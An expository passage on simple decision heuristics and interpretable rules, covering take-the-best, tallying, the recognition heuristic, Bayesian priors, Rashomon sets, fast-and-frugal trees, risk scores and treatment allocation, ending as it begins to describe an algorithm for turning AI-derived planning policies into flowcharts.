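A single example therefore gets the learner to 83% of the maximum accuracy possible with this cue. A 70% cue is almost the worst case. With a 90% cue, one example gives 82% accuracy, which is 91% of the maximum, because one example usually reveals a strong cue's direction. With a very weak cue, getting the direction wrong barely lowers accuracy.

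Ranking two cues takes more examples than learning their directions. If the directions are known and one cue is right in 80% of pairs and the other in 60%, the better cue has only a 0.6 probability of ranking first after one informative pair. Using the top-ranked cue then gives an expected accuracy of 72%, which rises to 73.9% after three pairs. Always using the better cue would give 80%. Tallying needs the directions but not the ranking, so it should do well when examples are scarcest. In Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 data sets, it was generally the most accurate method at the start of learning.

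These results address a 2008 objection to take-the-best. Michael Dougherty and two colleagues questioned whether it is frugal, since someone would need 30,627 pairwise comparisons to rank the cues for the German cities. Şimşek and Buckmann reply that a few independent comparisons are enough to give a useful rule.

These few pairs must be informative ones. The capital cue differs in so few pairs that a learner drawing pairs at random would need about 50 to get one from which she could learn anything about it. But people often know a cue's direction before they see any data. Doctors already know that low oxygen saturation is a bad sign, and with that kind of knowledge, a doctor could use the 70% cue with 70% accuracy from the first patient.

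### When recognising fewer options helps

The best-known less-is-more effect works differently, because it doesn't involve estimating anything. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly said San Diego. About half of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, and Goldstein and Gigerenzer suggest they used this as a clue. When someone recognises only one of two options, the recognition heuristic is to choose that one.

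A group that small proves little, but the effect also follows from arithmetic. Suppose there are 100 cities and a person recognises *n* of them. Pairs of cities are then of three kinds:

- In *n*(100 − *n*) pairs she recognises exactly one city and chooses it. She is right in a proportion α of these pairs, the recognition validity.
- In *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs she recognises both and has to use what else she knows. She is right in a proportion β, the knowledge validity.
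- In (100 − *n*)(99 − *n*)/2 pairs she recognises neither and guesses, so she is right half the time.

Suppose a person comparing pairs from a set of 100 cities is right 80% of the time when she recognises only one city (α = 0.8), 60% when she recognises both (β = 0.6), and 50% when she recognises neither and has to guess. If she recognises 50 cities, she faces 2,500 pairs of the first kind and 1,225 of each of the others. She gets 2,000 + 735 + 612.5 = 3,347.5 of the 4,950 pairs right, or 67.6%. Someone who recognises all 100 cities can never use recognition and scores 60%. The best score, 68.1%, goes to someone who recognises 60 cities, and someone who recognises only 20 does as well as someone who recognises all 100.

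The calculation assumes that α and β are the same for everyone. *Recognition-based inference* (Pachur, 2010) states this condition as α and β being uncorrelated with the number of objects a person recognises. If they are correlated, the effect can easily disappear. If the person who recognises 50 cities had a recognition validity of 0.65 instead of 0.8, she would score 60.1%, practically the same as the person who recognises all of them, even though her α would still be higher than her β.

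Lee (2015), in *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect*, tested this effect with 225 students, who compared pairs of cities in four countries and marked the ones they recognised. When they recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it ten times as often as the other, and those choices were right 74% of the time. When they recognised both, they were right only 64% of the time. The conditions for the effect were therefore met, yet students who recognised a moderate number of cities did not outperform those who recognised many. Accuracy rose slowly with the number of cities recognised, and the data supported a straight line at least 15 times as strongly as a curve with a peak in the middle.

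Lee traces the discrepancy to α, which was lowest for students in the middle of the range. That makes sense, because people who know only a few foreign cities usually know the biggest ones, and people who know nearly all of them are missing only the small ones. In both cases, recognition separates large cities from small ones very well. For people in the middle, recognition depends more on accidents such as where they went on holiday.

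Smithson (2010), in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic*, calls the evidence for the less-is-more effect equivocal. He lists experiments that found the effect, one that found it small, and others in which less knowledge was only as good as more. It is safer to conclude that recognition can be a good cue than that knowing less makes people more accurate. An adviser can make this cue useless by describing all the options, because the reader then recognises every one.

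### The Bayesian counterargument

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude from less-is-more effects that minds would gain nothing from more complex strategies, even with unlimited information and computing power. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) disagree in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They argue that ignoring information helps only when the alternative is using it badly, as ordinary regression does on small samples because it relies entirely on the data. On their account, a method that combines the data with suitable prior knowledge should do better than both regression and the heuristic.

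Their case rests on a family of models that has tallying at one end and a form of regression at the other. They call it the half-ridge model, and it works as follows:

1. Code each pair of options. A cue gets +1 if it favours the left option, −1 if it favours the right one and 0 if there is no difference. The outcome is +1 or −1.
2. Before looking at the data, assume that each cue's weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation η. A small η is a strong prior, meaning a firm belief that the weights are small. This much is ridge regression, a standard method that pulls estimated weights towards zero.
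3. Assume that the direction of every cue is known, and cut off the half of the bell curve on the wrong side of zero. This is the "half" in the name.
4. Combine the prior with the training pairs by Bayes' rule, and take the average of the resulting distribution for each weight.
5. For a new pair, use these averages as the weights in a weighted additive rule.

As η shrinks towards zero, so do all the weights. But a choice between two options depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so dividing them all by η doesn't change any choice. Parpart and colleagues prove that every rescaled weight then approaches the same value, √(2/π), or about 0.8. In the limit all cues count equally, which is tallying. This happens because the data shift a weight by an amount proportional to η², while the width of the prior is proportional to η. When η is tiny, the data's contribution is negligible next to the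 prior's, and only the known direction of each cue affects the choice.

A small invented example shows what happens in between. It has 12 training pairs and three uncorrelated cues. The first cue is right in 11 pairs, and each of the other two is right in seven. The noise variance is 1, as in Parpart and colleagues' simulations.

| Width of the prior (η) | First cue's weight relative to each of the others | Choice when the first cue opposes both others |
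|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.8 | Follow the first cue |
| 1 | 2.7 | Follow the first cue |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | Follow the other two |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | Follow the other two |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | Follow the other two |
| Approaching zero | 1 | Follow the other two |

Parpart and colleagues ran the half-ridge model on the 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to show how well heuristics perform. They trained it on 10, 20 or 115 pairs, tested it on the rest and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of data set and training size. A prior of intermediate strength beat tallying on all 20 data sets at every training size.

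Tallying also lost to the other extreme, the regression with known directions. The less-is-more effect returned when Parpart and colleagues used ordinary regression, which has to learn the directions. Tallying beat ordinary regression on 11 of the 20 data sets with 10 or 20 training pairs. Much of tallying's advantage over regression therefore seems to come from regression getting cue directions wrong. A designer who knows the directions can prevent these errors and still weight the cues.

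The argument for take-the-best is less direct and uses a second model, in which a strong prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap, leaving weights that amount to the cues' validities. The prior doesn't make the model stop at one cue, so Parpart and colleagues add a separate decision rule that follows the cue that most strongly favors one option. With this rule, the model becomes take-the-best as the prior gets stronger, and with a counting rule it becomes tallying. They acknowledge that the model is artificial, since it treats one outcome as several copies. Intermediate priors did best in this model too.

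### Setting the prior and carrying out the result

A defender of heuristics can reply that someone has to choose the strength of the prior. The theorem that more information never hurts assumes a correct prior, and the simulations don't show that a designer could find a good one. Parpart and colleagues tried 21 strengths and looked at which did best on the test pairs. A designer with 10 training pairs can't do that, and using those pairs to pick a strength would bring back some of the variance that the prior was supposed to remove. However, they report that the best strength was roughly the same at all three sample sizes, so a designer who has found a good value for a task could keep it as data accumulate, although the best value may differ between tasks.

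Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, largely avoid the problem. They first fit a heuristic to the training data, then run a regression that pulls the weights towards the heuristic's weights instead of towards zero. On the same 20 data sets, with 50 training pairs, this method predicted well at every prior strength. If the prior is too strong, the user ends up with tallying or take-the-best, which still perform respectably. Ordinary ridge regression and a regression that pulled the weights towards shuffled values both got worse when the prior was too strong. The heuristic is a good starting point that the data can correct when there are enough of them.

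Two other papers question whether using all the cues should always be the goal. Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu (2010), in *Why recognition is rational*, identify conditions in which overweighting one predictor is the minimax choice, meaning that it minimizes the worst possible error. This matters to a designer who knows too little about the environment to defend any particular prior. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that an agent unsure how reliable its cues are should consult them in order of validity and stop after a certain number. The paper presents this as equivalent to take-the-best, but an agent that stops after three cues, for example, may still add up all three, while take-the-best bases its decision on one.

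The other main reply is that people can't do the calculations the intermediate model requires. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain can do them. For AI advice, the objection doesn't apply if a computer produces the recommendation, and the designer should use whichever prior predicts best. If the doctor has to apply the rule herself, the fair comparison is with other rules she can apply.

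Sometimes the two options coincide. In the example with three cues, weights of 1.9, 1 and 1 always give the same choices as counting the cues and following the first cue if there is a tie. Lowering the first weight to 1.4 or 1.04 doesn't change any of these choices. A person can easily follow the counting rule, and it uses more of the data than plain tallying, which would guess at every tie. With ten cues there will rarely be such a simple equivalent, but looking for one takes a designer little effort.

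### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The number of parameters alone does not determine a rule's variance, which depends on how much the finished rule changes when the sample changes. The half-ridge model has three weights at every prior strength, but with a strong prior they hardly change with the sample. The two versions of take-the-best both produce only an ordered list of cues, yet their variance differs. A designer can measure how much a rule changes by building it many times from different subsets of the data.

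Neural networks, the extreme case, can have far more parameters than training examples and still predict new cases well, partly because the training procedure favours some of the many solutions that fit the data over others. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) notes that enormously complex networks dominate work on images and language, and explains that those problems contain little noise in the sense used above. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Rudin argues that very simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones on noisy problems with data in tables.

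Rudin learned this from a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. None of the complex methods the team tried improved on logistic regression. Power engineers could also read the regression and point out mistakes in the data, which made the predictions better.

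### Many models that are almost equally good

The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to describe how many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given type whose error is within some margin, such as one percentage point, of the best model's error. If that set is large, it may well include a simple model.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why noise tends to increase the share of models under consideration that perform close to the best. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do visibly worse on new cases than on the training data. An analyst who checks for this switches to a simpler type of model, and among simpler models a larger share are close to the best.

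Noise in the recorded outcomes brings models' measured error rates closer together. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 15%. If 20% of the recorded outcomes are flipped at random, the first model's measured error becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the second's becomes 29%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. It is also harder to detect, because with 100 test cases the standard error of the first model's error rate rises from 3 points to 4.4.

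Semenova and colleagues flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 data sets and counted the decision trees in each Rashomon set. On average, the number rose as they added noise. Across 19 data sets, simpler types of model, such as shallow trees, had a larger share of their models in the set. They note that the evidence linking noise to larger sets is mostly experimental, because they have no tight mathematical bounds.

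In an earlier paper, *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr show that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists. The most important assumption is that simple models can closely imitate complex ones. They also suggest a practical sign that such a model exists, which is that several very different algorithms all reach about the same accuracy. This remains a hypothesis, but it is easy to check, and a designer can use it to judge whether a search for a simple rule is likely to succeed.

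This argument has limits. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes trees and point scores too elaborate to use from memory. Noise also doesn't create a simple rule where none exists. In the task of matching bolts and nuts, flipping 20% of the outcomes at random would lower the accuracy of the best fast-and-frugal tree from 75% to 65% and that of an ordinary tree from 100% to 80%, which still leaves a large gap of 15 percentage points. So noise isn't sufficient for many methods to do equally well, and it isn't necessary either. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with very little noise, on which almost any method does well.

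When many models perform almost equally well, a designer can pick the one that users find easiest, but the choice is partly arbitrary. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) argues that when a large share of models are near-optimal, which one is selected reflects random variation in the data, and that this instability should be measured because nobody can fix it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates three things to measure: how many near-optimal models there are, how often their predictions differ, and how far they rely on different cues.

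The last two matter most to the person who receives the advice. Two trees can be equally accurate over a thousand patients and still classify one of them differently, or classify her the same way for different reasons. Dr. Devlin could explain how her tree classified a patient as low-risk, but an equally accurate tree might have classified the same patient as high-risk. Before relying on her tree, she would want to know how often that happens, and for which patients.

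## Building a rule from data

Two equally accurate trees can disagree about a patient because building a tree involves choices that the data don't fully determine. Phillips and colleagues list four: which cues to use, where to split a numeric cue, in what order to check the cues, and which result for each cue ends the search. Many builders also prune the tree by removing cues that contribute too little.

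### A tree built by hand

A person can make these choices with pencil and paper when there are few cues and few cases. In an example from Martignon and colleagues, Dr. Devlin builds a tree to decide which patients are at high risk of a heart attack and should go to the coronary care unit instead of an ordinary bed. Her data cover 89 patients, 15 of whom had a heart attack. She has three yes-or-no cues: chest pain, a raised ST segment (part of the heart's electrical trace), and at least one of four other typical symptoms.

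Sending everyone to the unit would catch all 15 heart attacks but cause 74 false alarms, so Dr. Devlin tries each cue alone. Of the 50 patients with chest pain, 12 (24%) had a heart attack. Of the 33 with a raised ST segment, 13 (39%) did. These percentages are the cues' positive predictive values, the share of flagged patients who are ill. She puts the ST segment first because its value is higher.

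Two heart attacks remain among the patients without a raised ST segment. If she also sends everyone with chest pain to the unit, she catches both, but the positive predictive value drops to 25%. She therefore adds a last question for patients who have chest pain without a raised ST segment, and sends them to the unit only if they have one of the other symptoms. The tree still catches every heart attack, and its positive predictive value rises to 30%.

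That perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds. A tree that misses 18% of heart attacks would still catch 15 in a row about once in 20 tries. Dr. Devlin also chose the questions by looking at the same 89 patients, which makes the tree look better than it is.

### Candidate cues and thresholds

Experts, existing records or a language model can suggest candidate cues. The builder should leave out any cue that the user won't have in time, however well it predicts, such as a fluoroscopy result for an ambulance crew. Each extra candidate also raises the chance that a useless cue will look good by luck. *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) shows that, for rules that compare two options cue by cue, as take-the-best does, the number of examples needed to come close to the best rule grows in proportion to the number of cues.

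Next, the builder needs a threshold for every numeric cue. Max and Zig-Zag, two construction methods from Martignon and her co-authors, use the median. Because the median doesn't depend on who was ill, it can't fit noise in the outcomes, but it can be a poor place to split. For example, the doctors in Tübingen treated an oxygen saturation below 90% as a warning sign. In a data set where most patients breathe normally, the median would be well above 90%, so splitting there would put many healthy people in the "low oxygen" group.

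The default algorithm in the FFTrees package, ifan, tries 20 equally spaced thresholds between a numerical cue's lowest and highest values. It tests each threshold in both directions, classifying patients either above or below it as ill, and keeps the option with the highest balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of ill patients whom the rule classifies as ill) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it classifies as healthy). If a cue consists of categories, such as types of chest pain, ifan adds categories to the "ill" or "healthy" side one at a time as long as balanced accuracy rises.

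The search tries 40 options for each numeric cue, so it may pick one that fits noise. A single extreme value can also stretch the range so far that most of the 20 thresholds fall where there are hardly any patients. With few cases, a threshold that doctors already use is often safer.

### Ranking the cues and choosing the exits

Max and Zig-Zag rank cues by positive predictive value and negative predictive value (the share of patients with a negative result who are healthy). The FFTrees package adds ifan and a variant, dfan.

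| Method | Order of the cues | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| Max | By the higher of the cue's two predictive values | "Ill" if the positive value is higher, "healthy" if the negative value is |
| Zig-Zag | Best positive value for each "ill" exit, best negative value for each "healthy" exit | Alternate between "ill" and "healthy" |
| ifan | By balanced accuracy on all cases | Try every exit structure and keep the best tree |
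| dfan | By balanced accuracy on the cases that earlier questions left undecided | Try every exit structure and keep the best tree |

Max and Zig-Zag select exits for their individual reliability and do not optimise any measure of the whole tree. They have no setting for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and they keep every cue in the tree.

By default, ifan keeps the four best cues, which allow eight exit structures. It builds all eight trees, removes lower questions that decide fewer than 10% of the cases, and picks the tree with the highest weighted accuracy:

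*w* × sensitivity + (1 − *w*) × specificity

Pruning can make two trees identical, which is probably why Phillips and Neth (2025) report seven trees for the heart-disease data instead of eight in *Overview*, the package's guide. The user sets *w* between 0 and 1, and a higher *w* puts more weight on avoiding misses. This weight normally affects only the final choice among the trees. Phillips and colleagues found that using it earlier, to set thresholds and rank cues, tended to produce trees with lower weighted accuracy.

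### Four trees from the same three cues

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and a doctor has three cues. Cue A has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.8, B has 0.7 and 0.7, and C has 0.6 and 0.9. The cues are independent among the ill and among the healthy. If the doctor always checks A, then B, then C, four exit structures are possible. In the table, each structure is named by which positive results lead to "ill".

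| Tree | Exit after A | Exit after B | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Positive: ill | Positive: ill | 0.976 | 0.504 | 4.8 | 396.8 |
| A, or both B and C | Positive: ill | Negative: healthy | 0.884 | 0.776 | 23.2 | 179.2 |
| A plus B or C | Negative: healthy | Positive: ill | 0.704 | 0.926 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| All three | Negative: healthy | Negative: healthy | 0.336 | 0.994 | 132.8 | 4.8 |

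The numbers are averages over many such groups, so they needn't be whole. With the tree "A, or both B and C", A is positive for 160 of the 200 ill patients. B is positive for 28 of the other 40, and C is positive for 16.8 of those 28. The tree therefore catches 160 + 16.8 = 176.8 ill patients and misses 23.2. Of the 800 healthy patients, A is wrongly positive for 160. B is wrongly positive for 192 of the remaining 640, and C for 19.2 of those 192, so there are 160 + 19.2 = 179.2 false alarms.

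The best tree depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The next table gives the total harm from each tree's errors, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

| Tree | A miss costs 2 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 406 | 445 | **493** |
| A, or both B and C | 226 | **411** | 643 |
| A plus B or C | **178** | 651 | 1,243 |
| All three | 270 | 1,333 | 2,661 |

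"A plus B or C" is the best of the four rules if a miss is between 0.74 and 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. "A, or both B and C" is best between 3.3 and 11.8 times, and "any of the three" is best above 11.8. The builder therefore only needs to know which of these ranges the ratio falls in.

Changing the exits works like moving a cutoff. If A is worth 4 points, B 2 and C 1, as in the heart-disease example, the four trees classify a patient as ill at or above 1, 3, 5 and 7 points, respectively. *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) connects such trees with signal-detection theory, in which a decision maker also trades misses against false alarms by moving a cutoff.

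In FFTrees, the cost of a miss has to go into the weight *w*. If a miss costs *k* false alarms, the right setting satisfies

*w*/(1 − *w*) = *k* × (number of ill)/(number of healthy)

For these patients, *w* is 0.71 if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.83 if it is 20 times as bad. The default of 0.5 treats each miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, because there are four healthy patients for every ill one. If 1% of patients were ill, the same default would treat a miss as 99 times as bad.

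### What the construction methods do with these cues

Max would build the tree that diagnoses illness only when all three cues are positive. Since 80% of the patients are healthy, a negative result is right at least 90% of the time for each cue, while a positive result is right only 37% to 60% of the time. Every early exit therefore leads to "healthy", and the tree misses two thirds of the ill patients even though those exits are reliable.

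Zig-Zag would start with a "healthy" exit on A, continue with an "ill" exit on C, which has the best positive predictive value, and finish with B. This tree classifies every patient the same way as "A plus B or C". Swapping the last two questions of a fast-and-frugal tree never changes a classification if the exit between them still leads to the same decision. If that exit leads to "ill", one positive result out of the two is enough to classify the patient as ill, and if it leads to "healthy", both must be positive.

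With its default settings, ifan would also rank C above B. Its best tree before pruning is "A, or both B and C", with a balanced accuracy of 0.83. But in the order A, C, B, only 88 of the 1,000 patients reach the last question, which is below the 10% minimum, so ifan removes it. This leaves the two-question tree "A or C", with 16 misses, 224 false alarms and a balanced accuracy of 0.82. If a miss counts as 10 false alarms, this tree's errors total 384, less than for any of the four trees in the table. Shorter trees are therefore worth trying even when all the cues are informative.

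The order of the last two questions still affects how many tests patients need. In the heart-disease tree from Phillips and colleagues, the question about chest pain costs $1 and fluoroscopy costs $100.90. Of the 153 patients in their test data, 81 had a normal thallium scan. The chest-pain question came next, so only 30 of those 81 needed fluoroscopy. In the reverse order, all 81 would have needed it, and the classifications would have been the same.

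Phillips and colleagues also suggest asking about chest pain before the thallium scan, which costs $102.90, because the two cues are about equally accurate. That would save more money, but patients with both chest pain and a defect on the scan would move from high risk to low risk, so the new tree would need its own test. The 2017 version of FFTrees calculates the cost of using a tree but ignores costs when building it.

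### Why ranking cues one at a time can be enough

Like ordinary take-the-best, ifan ranks all the cues once and ignores how they overlap, while dfan is greedy and re-ranks the remaining cues at each step, using only the cases not yet decided. Re-ranking makes no difference in the three-cue example because the cues are independent given whether a patient is ill. Among patients with a negative result on A, C still detects 60% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy.

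Re-ranking also has the same variance problem as greedy take-the-best, because it estimates C's sensitivity from fewer patients. The standard error of that estimate is 3.5 percentage points with all 200 ill patients, but 7.7 points with only the 40 who test negative on A.

The greedy method is better when cues overlap heavily and data are plentiful. If C were nearly a copy of A, it would add almost no information about patients who test negative on A, yet a one-time ranking might still put it second. In simulations by Phillips and colleagues, the one-time ranking (ifan) and the greedy method (dfan) were virtually identical in accuracy, so such overlap was either rare or made little difference.

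Sometimes the order of the later cues hardly matters. Şimşek and Buckmann point out that when take-the-best starts with a numeric cue, that cue differs between almost any two options and so settles nearly every pair. They also report earlier results for the German cities, where the best possible order of the nine cues was right for 75.8% of the pairs used to find it. Greedy ranking reached 75.6%, ranking by validity 74.2%, and random orders 70.0% on average. The best order was only 1.6 percentage points ahead of ranking by validity, even on the data that favour it most.

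### Why the best-fitting order is hard to find

Nine cues can be arranged in 362,880 orders, and 20 cues in more than two billion billion. Schmitt and Martignon prove that finding the best order for comparing pairs is NP-complete. This means that no method, even one that avoids checking every order, can be fast on every large problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Their proof shows that a fast way to order cues would also solve a well-known hard problem called vertex cover. Imagine a city that wants cameras on as few street corners as possible, but with a camera on at least one end of every street. The proof turns the map into a cue-ordering problem:

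1. Each corner gets a cue, and there is one extra cue.
2. Each street gets a pair of options that the rule judges correctly only if the cue for one of the street's two corners comes before the extra cue.
3. Each corner gets a pair that the rule judges wrongly if that corner's cue comes before the extra cue.

Putting a corner's cue ahead of the extra cue corresponds to installing a camera there. Doing so covers the streets that meet at the corner and adds one error. The smallest possible number of errors therefore equals the smallest number of cameras that covers every street.

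Schmitt and Martignon prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an order whose errors stay within any fixed multiple of the minimum. The greedy method's guarantee is weaker because the multiple can grow with the number of cues, but it still ensures that the method always finds an error-free order if there is one.

Ranking cues by validity can miss an order that makes no errors. Suppose there are eight pairs. Cue P settles pairs 1 to 4, always correctly. Q is wrong on pairs 1 and 2 and right on 5, 6 and 7. R is wrong on pair 5 and right on 6, 7 and 8. R has a validity of 75% and Q only 60%, so take-the-best checks P, R, Q and gets pair 5 wrong. But Q makes no errors on the pairs that P leaves undecided, so the greedy method checks P, Q, R and gets all eight pairs right.

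These theorems matter less for rules that people will carry out themselves, because those rules are short. With 13 yes-or-no cues whose directions are known, there are 17,160 ways to choose and order four of them. Each ordering allows eight exit structures, which gives 137,280 fast-and-frugal trees, and a computer can test them all quickly. For comparing options, *Randomized Algorithms* describes an exact method that is practical for small problems. The more serious obstacle is that the order that best fits past cases may not best predict new ones.

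### Optimal sparse trees

A builder who doesn't need an exit at every question can search for an optimal sparse tree. A common approach minimises the share of errors plus a penalty for each endpoint, or place where the tree gives a decision. With a penalty of one percentage point, an extra endpoint has to prevent at least ten errors per 1,000 patients.

In the three-cue example, the best tree under this penalty classifies a patient as ill only if A and C are both positive. It makes 120 errors and has three endpoints, for a total of 12% + 3% = 15%. "A plus B or C" makes 118.4 errors but has four endpoints, so its total is 15.8%. The best tree happens to be fast-and-frugal. It is optimal only for the objective the builder chose, which weights misses and false alarms equally, so it misses 104 of the 200 ill patients.

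In *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial time*, He and Little (2025) note that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard in general, but they give an exact method for trees with a fixed number of questions, *K*. The method finds the best tree for each possible set of *K* questions and keeps the best one overall. With *N* cases and *M* possible questions, the number of steps is at most proportional to *K*! × *N* × *M*^*K*. For 1,000 cases and 40 possible questions, this product is about 400 million for a tree with three questions and 3 quadrillion for a tree with six.

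An exact search guarantees that no other tree of the same size does better on the training data than the one it finds. If that tree still makes too many errors, the builder knows to look for better cues or allow a larger tree instead of trying another algorithm. He and Little argue that several published algorithms for optimal trees contain mistakes, so it makes sense to check such software on a problem small enough to solve by brute force.

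### Risk scores and rounded regressions

An integer risk score gives each cue a small whole number of points, and a printed table turns the total into a probability. Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and their colleagues proposed an easy way to build such a score, called select-regress-and-round:

1. Select a few cues by adding them to a regression one at a time, each time choosing the cue that improves it most.
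2. Fit a logistic regression with only those cues, using a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is a small number *M*, and round them all to whole numbers.

In the three-cue example, a logistic regression on unlimited data would need no penalty and would have weights of 2.77 for A, 1.69 for B and 2.60 for C. With *M* = 2, these become 2, 1.2 and 1.9, which round to 2, 1 and 2. With *M* = 1, all three round to 1, so the score is the same as tallying.

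| Points | Patients | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 408 | 1% |
| 1 | 184 | 6% |
| 2 | 172 | 15% |
| 3 | 124 | 50% |
| 4 | 40 | 72% |
| 5 | 72 | 93% |

The advantage over a tree is that the same points work however bad a miss is, and only the cutoff has to change. If a miss is as bad as 2 false alarms, the doctor should classify patients with 3 or more points as ill, which means that at least two cues are positive. The errors then add up to the equivalent of 163 false alarms, compared with 178 for the best of the four trees. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the cutoff is 2 points and the score gives the same classifications as "A or C". At 20 false alarms, the cutoff is 1 point and the score matches "any of the three".

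No rule using these three cues can beat the score at those costs, but the example favours the score because its cues are independent given illness, which makes a weighted sum the right model. Real cues may interact. The doctor also has to add up points to use the score, and will usually need more test results than with a tree.

Rounding can also discard too much. Suppose one cue has a weight of 1 and ten others have 0.2 each. With *M* = 2, the large weight becomes 2 and the small ones become 0.4, which rounds to zero. The ten small cues disappear, although together they carry twice the weight of the large one. RiskSLIM, a method by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, avoids the separate rounding step by searching directly for the whole-number points that best fit the data, with a penalty for each cue used. It can also report how far its score might be from the best possible one. It needs specialised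 optimisation software, while select-regress-and-round needs only ordinary regression software.

### From classifying patients to choosing treatments

Deciding who should get a treatment can require a different tree from identifying who is ill. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, by Sofia Ek and Dave Zachariah, uses fast-and-frugal trees to make treatment decisions. The goal is to minimise the share of all patients who have a bad outcome, while limiting the share of treated patients who have one. Ek and Zachariah call this second share the treatment risk, because these patients went through side effects without recovering.

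In one simulation, patients are evenly spread between the ages of 30 and 80. Without treatment, 80% have a bad outcome. With treatment, the probability of a bad outcome rises steadily from 0% at age 30 to 50% at age 80. Treating everyone gives the fewest bad outcomes, 25%, and the treatment risk (the share of treated patients who have a bad outcome) is then also 25%. If that risk is limited to 10%, a rule based on age can treat patients only up to 50, and bad outcomes rise to 52% of all patients. Many people who would benefit from treatment can therefore go untreated under a strict limit.

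The method has to learn such a rule from past data and keep the treatment risk below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%:

1. Split the past cases at random into two parts.
2. On one part, grow a tree for each of many provisional limits, allowing a new question only if the estimated treatment risk stays within that limit.
3. On the other part, calculate an upper confidence bound for each tree's treatment risk.
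4. Going up from the strictest provisional limit, consider trees only as long as every bound so far is below the real limit. Among those, choose the tree with the lowest estimated share of bad outcomes.

Past data can mislead if doctors chose treatments for reasons that nobody recorded. The builder therefore sets a number, Γ, to limit how much these hidden factors could have multiplied or divided the odds of treatment. In a simulation where the true value was 2, the guarantee held when Ek and Zachariah set Γ to 2 and failed when they assumed no hidden factors (Γ = 1). The builder can't determine the right value from the data. Ek and Zachariah suggest leaving out the most influential recorded factors one at a time to see how much the odds change.

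They also applied the method to 4,218 pupils from a randomised trial of class size in Tennessee. The treatment was a small class in first grade, and a bad outcome was a test score at or below the median. With limits of 35% and 40%, the method produced two-question trees that assigned only some pupils to small classes. It assigned none of them when the limit was low and all of them when it was high.

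The class-size data also show a weakness in how treatment risk is defined. A pupil who would have scored above the median in any class counts as a success for the small class. A strict limit on this risk therefore favours giving small classes to pupils who were likely to do well anyway, even if weaker pupils would benefit more. The guarantee applies only to the average over all treated people, so the risk can exceed the limit in a particular group. Ek and Zachariah suggest controlling the risk separately in groups where it may differ, but this would leave fewer cases for building and checking each tree.

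## Having an AI system propose the rule

All these construction methods need past cases with known outcomes, which some decisions lack. Someone planning a trip or comparing mortgages first has to decide what to look up, and nobody keeps records of which lookups were worth the time. An AI system can work out a good procedure for such a task in simulation, or draw on written sources, and then give people a short version.

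### Strategies that count the cost of thinking

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, used a computer game to study what to look up before making a choice. A monkey climbs a tree by one of six three-step routes, and every step hides a gain or a loss. Before choosing a route, the player can uncover any step for $1. In one version, first steps are worth between −4 and 4, second steps between −8 and 8, and last steps −48, −24, 24 or 48, with equal probability.

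The system searches for the best policy, meaning a rule that fixes the next action in every situation. Here the situations are states of the player's knowledge, and the actions are to uncover one more step or to stop. Each lookup costs $1, and stopping pays the expected value of the route that looks best at that point. The policy therefore maximises

expected value of the chosen option − cost of finding it

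Suppose the player has found a last step worth 24 and is thinking of uncovering another. If we ignore the earlier steps, the new one changes her choice only if it is worth 48. That has a probability of 1/4 and would gain her 24, so the lookup is worth 6 on average. It costs 1, so she should make it. Once she has found a 48, no other last step can be better, and she should normally stop. First steps are hardly worth uncovering, because they differ by 8 at most.

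The full calculation is much larger. Skirzyński and colleagues count more than 16 million possible states of knowledge, but they could still solve their three versions of the game exactly. For larger problems, their group uses reinforcement learning, in which a program approaches the best policy by trial and error. Both methods produce a policy that no player could read or remember.

### From a policy to a flowchart

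An algorithm called AI-Interpret turns such a policy into a short logical formula. In the monkey game, it worked like this:

1. Run the policy and record what it does. Skirzyński and colleagues used 64 recorded runs for each version.
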